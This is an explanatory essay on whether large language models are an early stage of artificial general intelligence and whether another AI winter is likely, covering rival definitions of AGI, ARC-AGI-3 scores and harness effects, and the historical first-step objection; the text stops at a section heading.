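# Are current AI systems an early stage of general intelligence, and will there be another AI winter?

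## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that its developers train to predict text. They usually train it further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made such models familiar to the public. OpenAI and several of its rivals say that developing these models leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine whose abilities roughly match a human's in breadth and level. Sceptics doubt this, and some instead expect another AI winter, a slump of several years in AI funding and interest like those the field has been through before.

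Much of the optimism about AI rests on the claims that ChatGPT and its successors are an early stage of general intelligence and that AI has become too useful and too well financed to go through another winter. People usually state these claims too loosely for anyone to check them.

The claim about general intelligence, or the precursor claim for short, is that someone will one day build AGI and that it will descend from today's language models. It could share their method, contain them as parts, or come out of research that people did with their help. Merely coming before AGI is not enough, since pocket calculators will have done that too. The claim is false if nobody ever builds AGI, or if the AGI that somebody builds doesn't descend from language models. The claim sets no date, so a person can believe both that ChatGPT is an early stage and that AGI is sixty years away.

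The no-winter claim needs a date, because nobody could confirm that a winter will never come. A workable version is that no AI winter will begin before the end of 2036. The ten-year period is a choice, and five or twenty years would also work. In *The end of the winters*, Fenollosa (2025) makes a similar optimistic case. He accepts that the stock market overvalues AI companies but argues that even the worst case would be only an "AI autumn".

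### How developers make a large language model

Developers start with a very large collection of text, such as web pages, books and computer code, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Its error, or loss, at each step is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. An algorithm then calculates how each of the network's adjustable numbers contributed to that error and changes each one slightly to reduce the loss. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens in a stage called pretraining.

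A task as simple as predicting text can produce clever behaviour because the text includes worked sums, legal arguments and bug reports. A network that gets a sum right will predict the last line of the working better than one that has only learned what sums look like. Pretraining therefore favours any internal arrangement that helps the network predict the content as well as the grammar. Believers and sceptics disagree, among other things, about how far such arrangements amount to understanding.

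A pretrained model continues text, so when given a question, it may well produce five more, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers use post-training to make it a better assistant. They first train the model on examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, they ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second network to predict which answer people will prefer, and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with that network. In reinforcement learning generally, a system makes attempts, receives a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely.

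For mathematics and programming, developers can often do without the human judges. The model makes many attempts at a problem, writing out long intermediate working, and a program checks the final answer or runs the code. Training then makes the model more likely to produce whatever the successful attempts contained. Models trained this way tend to write out a lot of working before they answer, so each use takes more computing power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power in the initial training.

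The last step is to turn the model into an agent by using ordinary software to run it in a loop. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code, and the model produces text that the software reads as a command. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces the next command. This repeats until the job is finished or abandoned. The model's adjustable numbers usually stay fixed throughout, so the agent retains only the text it has stored.

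A finished language model still produces its output one token at a time, but developers have by now trained that output to please human judges, solve checkable problems and complete long tasks. The common dismissal that language models only predict the next word leaves out this training. People who deny that "language models" can lead to AGI should say whether they mean the pretrained predictor or the whole system built around it, because an argument against one may not apply to the other.

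### What people mean by general intelligence

In everyday use, the term AGI is vague but has some meaning. Fortune (2025) describes AGI as an AI that can think and learn like a human across many tasks. That description combines breadth (many tasks) with level (like a human). A chess program plays better than humans but can do almost nothing else. Language models can do many tasks, so most of the argument is about their level and which abilities AGI requires.

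AGI has several rival definitions, but company leaders talk about it as if everyone had the same thing in mind. *Is an 'AI winter' coming?* (Kahn, 2025) collects some examples. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that human-level AI could arrive in 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AI that matches humans across all cognitive domains in five to ten years. Matching humans across all cognitive domains is much harder than matching them on many tasks, and a system could do the latter years before the former. Much of the disagreement about whether AGI is near comes from people using different definitions.

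### What counts as a winter

The phrase "AI winter" was in use by 1984, and its definitions have stayed fairly similar since. *Ten Years after ImageNet* (2022) defines AI winters as periods of disillusionment and scarce research funding. In Kahn's broader definition, enthusiasm wanes and investment in AI products, companies and research dries up. Neither definition treats a bad year on the stock market as a winter, yet commentators use the word for at least four different events.

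The most visible kind of downturn is a fall in share prices. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reported one in autumn 2026 that briefly took the Nasdaq-100 index 20 per cent below its October record. A share price is what one investor will pay another for part of a company, so the company loses no cash when the price drops. Any harm comes later, when the company wants to sell new shares or borrow.

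A fall in investment is distinct from a fall in share prices, because companies can keep investing through a stock-market slump if they have the cash, and can cut back while their shares are high. Investment here means the money that companies and their backers commit to AI. It includes venture capital for start-ups, spending on product development and, above all, capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power for data centres.

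Research funding pays people to find new methods, through government grants, university posts or company laboratories. It can also fall while investment continues. A firm might close the laboratory looking for new models but keep building data centres to serve the ones it already sells. Research funding and investment are more closely linked than they once were, though. Governments paid for most early AI research, but the money behind the present boom is almost entirely private, as Kahn points out, and a company in trouble would probably cut both.

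Finally, capabilities can stall, meaning that new models stop being noticeably better than old ones. This could happen even while investment remains high.

A winter requires a fall in research funding, investment and interest that lasts for years. A drop in share prices isn't enough. A field funded entirely by government grants could have a winter without one, although it is hard to imagine a winter today that left AI shares untouched. Stalled capabilities may well cause a winter, but they are not part of one. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *Between the Booms*, describes how start-ups lost their backers and attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999, while researchers revived the neural networks from which today's models come.

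Whether a downturn counts as an AI winter also depends on how much of the field it affects. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, Haigh argues that cuts at a few famous laboratories in the 1970s should not count as a winter because the field around them was growing quickly.

No source offers a threshold for how deep the fall must be to count as a winter. In the panel discussion published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the computer scientist Drew McDermott sketched a worst case in which every start-up fails, large companies lose interest, nobody can get money for anything related to AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. Ron Ohlander, who spoke for the American defence research agency DARPA, added milder possibilities, such as a shake-out or a retrenchment to conditions of four or five years earlier.

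Ohlander's scale gives odd results after a boom as steep as the present one. Fortune cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that worldwide AI spending would reach nearly $1.5 trillion in 2025 and pass $2 trillion in 2026. On those figures, a cut of a quarter from the 2026 level would return spending to about its 2025 level, and hardly anyone would call 2025 a winter. Such a cut would still ruin many companies that had borrowed in expectation of growth. To count as a winter, then, a fall in spending should be deep enough to undo several years of growth and last long enough that people leave the field or stop using its name. Some outcomes will be hard to classify by this standard.

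"Bubble" also has more than one meaning. Fenollosa uses it for share prices that are too high for the profits behind them. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a paper on how language researchers talk to journalists, uses it for public interest that exceeds what AI can do, and treats its bursting as a sharp decline in resources. A share-price bubble can burst without an AI winter, but a sharp decline in resources is already close to one.

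### Four possible outcomes

Under these definitions, either of the two claims can be true or false, regardless of whether the other is true. Each cell of the table describes one possible scenario.

| | No winter begins by the end of 2036 | A winter begins by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| **Language models are a precursor of AGI** | Revenue catches up with spending. Laboratories keep extending the present method, and one of the extensions reaches AGI. | Lenders lose patience and research budgets stay low for years. Small groups keep the method alive on cheaper chips, and their successors build AGI with it. |
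| **Language models are not a precursor of AGI** | Language models settle down as profitable office software. Spending holds up, but AGI never comes, or comes from an unrelated method. | Progress stalls, customers cancel and sponsors give up on the whole field. If AGI ever comes, it comes much later and by another road. |

All four cells are coherent, though people usually argue about the top-left and bottom-right, as if expecting endless funding had to go with believing the precursor claim, and expecting a collapse with doubting it. Language models could earn large sums without being a step towards general intelligence, as databases and search engines did. Or they could be a step towards it that investors funded too early. A winter would then delay AGI without refuting the precursor claim, because that claim doesn't say when AGI will arrive.

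The two claims are logically independent only in the sense that all four combinations of true and false are possible. The combinations need not be equally likely, and evidence about one claim can still bear on the other. If models stopped improving tomorrow, a winter would become more likely, and it would become less likely that current systems are an early stage of general intelligence.

### Why people tie the claims together

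Promises of AGI attract money. Haigh writes that the health of AI in its early decades depended on persuading wealthy sponsors that spectacular success was near. The sponsors have since changed, but the pitch is similar. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025) mentions the stream of stories about imminent AGI alongside the share price of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, which rose sixteenfold between October 2022 and October 2025. The pairing shows why the two subjects are discussed together, but it doesn't prove that the stories drove the price, since Nvidia was also selling a great many chips.

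Money, in turn, pays for progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Better models then make the promises more believable, which makes the next round of funding easier to raise.

The circle can run backwards too. Kahn finds that past winters all involved funders becoming disillusioned when promised advances failed to arrive. Trouble can also start in the stock market. Fakti.bg's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* (2026), a digest of American press coverage, describes how lower share prices make financing harder, companies postpone data centres, suppliers lose orders, and their lower revenues limit investment further. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, argues that the technology can thrive even as many of the companies financing it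 falter. That is logically possible, but whether it would happen depends on how much recent progress came from spending that a crash would cut.

The strength of these causal links is unknown. Heavy investment is poor evidence that AGI is coming, because investors may be mistaken or betting on ordinary software profits. A crash would be equally poor evidence that language models won't lead to AGI.

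Judging the two claims has to start with a definition of AGI, since a loose enough definition makes the precursor claim true today and a strict enough one puts it out of reach for decades. The next questions are what language models would have to contribute to count as a precursor, how fast their abilities have grown, and which abilities may be missing. Past slumps come next, because they are the only cases from which anyone can estimate how winters begin. After those come the financial questions of whether revenue can support the investment and what would happen to progress if spending stopped growing. All of these answers are needed to judge whether the share-price fall of 2026 is a market crash or the start of a winter. Forecasts come late, just before the verdict on the two claims, because every forecaster has already made some choice on each of these points, often without saying so.

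## Choosing a definition of general intelligence and applying it to current systems

Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology. He meant machines that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. A few years later, Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized the term among computer scientists as a name for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces this history and points out that the later wording doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Other definitions specify them, but so differently that a system can meet one definition and fail another even when everyone agrees about what it can do.

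### Two mathematical definitions

Legg's own attempt at precision leaves humans out altogether. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, treat intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they express it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), over every environment μ in the set E

The agent, π, is anything that receives observations and acts on them, such as a person, a rat or a program. An environment, μ, is what the agent interacts with, such as a maze or a game of chess. After each action, the environment returns a new observation and a numerical reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The set E contains every environment whose behaviour a computer program could describe and whose total reward is finite.

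K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment μ. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so an environment that takes ten bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes twenty has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter derive these weights from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that follows this principle will tend to do well in simple environments, which have the largest weights.

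IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would earn a very high reward at chess, but chess is only one term in the sum, with a small weight, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation, because that program earns at least some reward in almost every environment.

This definition measures intelligence on a scale, but it doesn't specify the point at which intelligence becomes general or equals a human's. Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that turning the formula into a practical test is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. If that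 objection succeeds, it seriously weakens the definition, because the razor supplies the weights and different weights could rank the same agents differently.

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can buy skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. When a system only has to reach a set level of skill, the formula is:

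I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value people place on solving it. C is a curriculum, a course of practice that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The sum runs over all such curricula. P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts. E is the relevant new information it receives while practising.

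One of Chollet's examples illustrates generalisation difficulty (GD). A program practises on two points on a line, with −0.75 labelled false and 0.15 labelled true. The shortest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also true. GD measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of a working solution is missing from the system's starting state and its simplest practice solution combined. If the simplest practice solution already works on new cases, GD is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

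Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. If two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, the one that needed four times as much prior knowledge and practice gets a quarter of the score. A chess program trained on ten million games may beat a child who has played ten and still count as far less intelligent. Chollet presents this as one useful definition among several. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his work, accepts that efficient learning is one way of showing intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Someone who wants a tax return checked, for example, has no reason to care how much practice the checker needed.

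### Three definitions that use people as the yardstick

Morris and her colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, rate systems by breadth and performance. A narrow system handles a clearly bounded set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new ones. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled human, a "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, and an "Expert" one reaches the 90th. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the two levels above these as "Virtuoso", at the 99th percentile, and "Superhuman", better than every human.

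Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023 they judged ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, so they classed these systems as Emerging AGI. They rated no public system as Competent AGI, the level they consider closest to what people had usually meant by AGI. They also count what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it, so a machine could qualify as a competent doctor even if the law kept it out of hospitals.

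The grid has no agreed list of tasks, so the word "most" is hard to apply. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had already taken a similar approach, with numerical scores. It sets the threshold for AGI at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts psychological tests designed for people, following Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities on the basis of a century of test results. Each of ten abilities counts for 10 per cent of the score, and a total of 100 per cent is AGI.

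| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The profile of scores is more useful than the total, because progress between the two models was very uneven. Neither model earned any points for retaining new information, such as an address the user had mentioned earlier in the day, and both lost all the retrieval points for avoiding invented facts. The equal weights favour breadth, and different weights would give a different total. Many well-educated adults might not score 100 per cent themselves, since the mathematics tests include calculus.

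OpenAI's 2018 charter sets an economic standard for AGI, defining it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues rank this standard as high as their Virtuoso level. They object that some parts of intelligence have no clear economic value, and that a capable system may fail to produce economic value for legal or social reasons.

The charter's wording is also ambiguous. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages. If physical work counts, a language model without a robot body is unlikely to qualify. The list of valuable work changes as AI improves, because a service that machines make almost free soon stops being a large part of the economy by value.

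### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, uses the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. The ARC-AGI tests are his practical substitute, and a foundation called ARC Prize now runs them. He reasoned that a fair test for people and machines should rely only on knowledge that humans are born with, such as knowing that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals, and a basic grasp of small numbers and geometry. It should not use language or even learned symbols like arrows.

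In the first two versions of the test, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent on a private set of puzzles that people solve easily. But accuracy leaves out much of what Chollet cares about. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

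The third version replaces the puzzles with turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced this version, scores systems on action efficiency, the number of moves they need to solve a game the first time they play it. An AI system beats the benchmark if it is at least as efficient as people, on average, across private games it has never seen.

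To set the human standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took, for each level, the median number of moves among those who finished it. The standard is therefore that of a typical successful player, since people who gave up on a level don't affect its median. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but that doesn't mean a typical person would score 100 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a low human score, but it is right to put the average below 100 per cent.

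Scores rose quickly during 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent and its successor GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 per cent, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent. In September ARC Prize published two results, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, for OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on the day it launched.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory management features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record when it grows too long.

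OpenAI had described the effect of these features in July, after looking into Sol's low score. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped its oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

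Memory made an even bigger difference to Astra. With reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter, far above its best Standard result with reasoning at maximum. The 99.9 per cent run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000. The effect also appears with software from other companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level.

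The Standard figure is the right one for comparing models, and TNW admits that its launch coverage wrongly compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. The higher figure seems fairer for judging whether any existing system can learn these games as efficiently as people, because human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. OpenAI's memory features are also available to any developer and do not contain solutions to the games. ARC Prize cares about the lower figure because it expects a future AGI to cope with the minimal interface too.

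With the Provider Adapter and reasoning at maximum, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines, but it says Astra has surpassed human parity on that measure. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said much the same in OpenAI's launch announcement. However, ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people learn to do.

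ARC-AGI-3 also differs from the formula behind it. Chollet's formula divides by priors plus experience, but the benchmark counts only moves made inside the game. The score therefore omits anything relevant that Astra learned in training, which the formula would include in the denominator. Chollet's 2019 paper advises against using such a test on systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes, which includes every large language model. New private games reduce the problem because nobody can memorise them, but practice on similar games would still help.

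### GPT-6 Astra under all five definitions

Only Chollet's definition has a published test result for Astra. The other four require measurements that nobody has reported.

| Definition | What someone would have to measure | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Expected reward in every computable environment, weighted towards simple ones | None possible, as the scale has no pass mark and nobody can compute the score |
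| *On the Measure of Intelligence* | Skill gained on unfamiliar tasks, relative to prior knowledge and practice | Human parity in one family of games with the Provider Adapter; unknown for human skills in general |
| Morris and colleagues | Percentile among skilled adults on most non-physical tasks, including learning new ones | At least Emerging; Competent is possible but unproven |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Results on tests of all ten abilities | No published score; AGI only if Astra has closed every gap that GPT-5 had |
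| OpenAI's charter | Results of unsupervised work against human workers across most of the economy | Unproven, and very likely a failure if physical work counts |

Astra's progress also depends on the definition used. It moved sharply towards general intelligence as Chollet measures it, but somewhat away from it on one economic measure. TNW reports tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in which Astra scored roughly 80 Elo points lower than its predecessor on a set of economically weighted tasks. In chess, where the Elo scale comes from, a player rated 80 points higher would be expected to score about 61 per cent. One benchmark is weak evidence about a whole economy, and on another test, of long pieces of knowledge work, Astra gained about as much as it had lost on this one.

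The harness problem would also arise in the ten-ability test. A model on its own, with fixed parameters, can't store anything new, so it would get no points for long-term memory and could never score above 90 per cent. A product that saves notes between conversations might earn some of those points. The examiners would first have to decide whether saved notes count as the system's memory, and that decision alone could change the score by several points.

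### The claim that AGI is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models of the time, such as GPT-4, were already AGI. Morris and colleagues summarize their argument as saying that generality is the essential property and that these models have it. The models could discuss a wide range of topics, perform many kinds of tasks, handle images as well as text, work in several languages and pick up a new task from a few examples or none. In early 2026, when the models were much better, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in a *Nature* comment that AGI already exists.

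Critics tend to underrate this position. People count as generally intelligent even if they can't do calculus, forget names or confidently get facts wrong, and it is reasonable to ask why a machine should have to do better. Language models also pass some versions of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. This was the best-known standard for machine intelligence for decades. Morris and colleagues accept that models pass but conclude that the test measures how easily people are fooled.

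They reply to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that general intelligence requires a minimum level of performance as well as breadth, so a model that can attempt any programming or mathematics problem but isn't reliably correct is not yet general. This was a strong reply in 2023, but it has weakened since, at least for mathematics, where Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks in 2025. It still applies to factual knowledge. Astra had a hallucination rate of 51 per cent on a knowledge benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, which is an improvement on 92 per cent but still too high to be acceptable in a competent colleague.

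A different reply is that some abilities are missing altogether. GPT-5's zero for long-term memory is the clearest case, since even a forgetful person can usually learn a colleague's name and still know it the next week. Chollet's definition suggests another gap, because the breadth of these models may reflect the amount of text they trained on more than any talent for learning. Astra's results on unfamiliar games make that reply harder to defend than it was in 2025.

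Aguilera Briones used several families of definitions to test one version of the claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based purely on task performance supported it. The grid, the psychological tests and Chollet's approach did not, and the economic approach was inconclusive without evidence that machines were replacing labour. He chose the definitions and did the scoring himself, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise shows that verdicts can differ between definitions but settles little about the models of late 2026.

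The remaining disagreement is largely about the purpose of the label "AGI". If AGI means a machine that can attempt nearly any intellectual task and does many of them well, it exists. But people have mostly cared about AGI because they expected it to do the work of skilled adults and to learn new work as it came along, and meeting the looser definition doesn't show that a machine can do either.

### Deciding the dispute by moving the definition

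Whether GPT-5's score of 57 per cent counts as AGI depends on the threshold. Someone who sets it at 50 per cent can say that AGI arrived in 2025, and someone who insists on 100 can say that it was still a long way off, even though they agree on every test result.

OpenAI is an example of the standard for AGI moving down. Its charter sets a demanding economic test. By 2024 Sam Altman had told an interviewer that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time", as quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. In September 2026, according to TNW, the company declared the AGI era based on the 99.9 per cent score. That score is impressive, but it comes from puzzle games and does not measure anything mentioned in the charter.

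Sceptics can raise the bar just as easily, by claiming after each success that the latest test never measured real intelligence. At the extreme, one definition collected in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires AGI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans, a standard that no human meets.

Some changes of definition are legitimate. Chess once looked like a good test of general intelligence, but Deep Blue showed that a machine could win without having any. It matters whether people commit to a definition before they see the results. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so its refusal to call Astra AGI is consistent. The weakness of its method is that it looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, and will always conclude that AGI has not been reached while it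 can find any.

People also have a financial reason to change the definition. Aguilera Briones observes that whoever sets it also determines when a company can announce success, which affects valuations and regulation. He recommends asking who wrote a definition, who profits from the verdict and who may revise it. An interested party can still propose a good definition, but it shouldn't certify that its own product has met it.

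Competent AGI, as Morris and colleagues define it, is the best available standard for judging whether language models are an early stage of AGI. It requires a system to be at least as good as the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks, including learning new ones. Current systems haven't clearly met this standard, so using it doesn't automatically make the precursor claim true, and ordinary skilled people do meet it in their own fields. It also doesn't depend on sales, whereas the charter's definition comes close to requiring that companies adopt the technology. That would confuse the arrival of general intelligence with the commercial demand that bears on whether there will be another winter. Because "most tasks" is vague, people will disagree about systems close to the standard, and the ten-ability profile can help by showing where a system still falls short of an educated adult.

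## What it would take for language models to be an early stage

If researchers build Competent AGI, whether today's language models were an early stage of it will depend on how they built it. They might use the method behind language models, include a language model as a component, use one as a research tool, or draw on resources that language models brought in. People who argue about the precursor claim often have different contributions in mind.

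### Four ways to be a precursor

Language models would most directly be an early stage of AGI if developers built AGI with the same method on a larger scale. They would still pretrain a neural network to predict text and improve it by reinforcement learning, and would reach AGI by adding data, computing power and refinements. A record of how they trained it would confirm this. Evidence against it would be several generations of larger models that kept improving at what they already did well but made no progress on an ability that AGI requires. Developers have already added human feedback, checkable problems and tools, and if every addition counts as the same method, no evidence could refute the claim. A reasonable limit is that pretraining must still supply most of the system's knowledge and skill.

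AGI could instead contain a language model as one component, with a separate memory or planner to supply what the model lacks. We could test how much the model contributes by removing it and seeing what the rest of the system can do. The model was essential if most of the abilities disappear, but if the system only loses its ability to chat, the model was a user interface, and calling it an early stage of AGI would be hard to justify. The gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows that it already depends heavily on the software around it.

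Language models could also be an early stage if researchers used them as tools to build a generally intelligent system that works quite differently. The models might write code, run experiments and propose designs, one of which succeeds. Laboratory records could confirm this by showing which ideas came from models and how long similar work took without them. AI companies already report that their models do a growing share of such work, though its effect on the pace of research is hard to measure. The models' contribution would have to be substantial, since word processors also help researchers. If researchers could have built the same system without the models a few months later, language models would not be an early stage in this sense.

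Finally, language models could attract the money, chips and people that AGI needs. The evidence would be in the accounts, data centres and staff records of whoever builds AGI. But contributing resources is not enough to make language models an early stage of AGI. Gamers paid for the development of graphics chips that researchers later used to train neural networks, yet nobody calls video games an early stage of ChatGPT. Spending on language models could even delay AGI, if it drew researchers away from a method that would have worked sooner.

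People who call ChatGPT an early stage of AGI usually seem to mean that the same method will produce AGI. Under criticism, they can easily retreat to the much safer claim that language models will be useful to whoever builds AGI. Both claims may be true, but evidence for the safer one does little to support the other.

### The first-step objection

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation in the 1950s, called the classic objection the fallacy of the successful first step. He thought AI researchers who got a computer to do something for the first time tended to treat the rest as routine engineering. He believed that going from nothing to a poor performance is a much smaller step than going from a poor performance to a good one.

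Machine translation was the example Bar-Hillel knew best. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) quotes his account of the early work, in which researchers quickly solved many problems and came to feel that a working system was close, but had solved the easy problems first. Five government agencies spent about $16 million on translation over ten years, and according to Dreyfus the main result was a better understanding of how complicated grammar and meaning are.

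In his paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus found a similar pattern of early success and later disappointment in game playing and problem solving. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Three years later, the chess program Simon had written with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice.

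Two other researchers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim tangible progress towards flight to the moon. The climber does get closer with every branch, but he can't climb higher than the tree. Dreyfus later argued more generally that calling something a first step already assumes that the last step will succeed.

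The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the objection in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Her first fallacy is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any impressive result must bring general AI closer. Her examples are Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3, which were each described as a step towards something bigger. She adds that Dreyfus thought the unexpected obstacle was always common sense.

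Her three examples look less alike now than they did in 2021. The methods behind Deep Blue and Watson have little to do with today's leading systems, whereas GPT-3 is a direct ancestor of ChatGPT. Calling each system a "first step" was poor evidence that it was one, but the description could still be true of some of them.

Applied to language models, the objection can be set out as an argument:

1. Language models keep getting better at many tasks.
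2. These improvements are progress towards AGI only if continuing in the same way would eventually produce AGI.
3. Nobody has good evidence that continuing in the same way would produce AGI.
4. So nobody has good evidence that these improvements are progress towards AGI.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second is true only if "progress" means progress by the same method. Building bigger engines would never have produced an aeroplane, but the Wright brothers still needed an engine. Similarly, a language model could become a component of AGI, or a tool for building it, even if no larger language model would ever be AGI. So the objection applies only to the version of the precursor claim that says AGI will come from the same method.

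The third premise is harder to assess. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket, launched in 1926, rose only about 12 metres, and a person could have got higher by climbing a tall tree. But the rocket was a precursor of the moon rockets because its mechanism could be scaled up and didn't need air to work. Similarly, the current abilities of language models don't show whether they are an early stage of general intelligence. It is more useful to ask why the method works and whether extending it overcomes known obstacles.

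Having no good evidence that language models lead to AGI is different from having evidence that they don't. Dreyfus went beyond the first-step objection when he claimed that the areas of intelligent activity are discontinuous "and that the boundary is near". He thought digital computers "necessarily have the least success" in some activities, and everyday language was his most striking example. Large language models run on digital computers and now handle everyday language very well.

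He also wrongly thought that programs relying on search would fail at chess. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accused him of "a budget of fallacies". By then Dreyfus had lost a game to a chess program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, largely by searching. These mistakes don't refute the first-step objection, because it concerns what early success can prove and involves no prediction about where progress will stop.

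### Why language models differ from the programs of the 1960s

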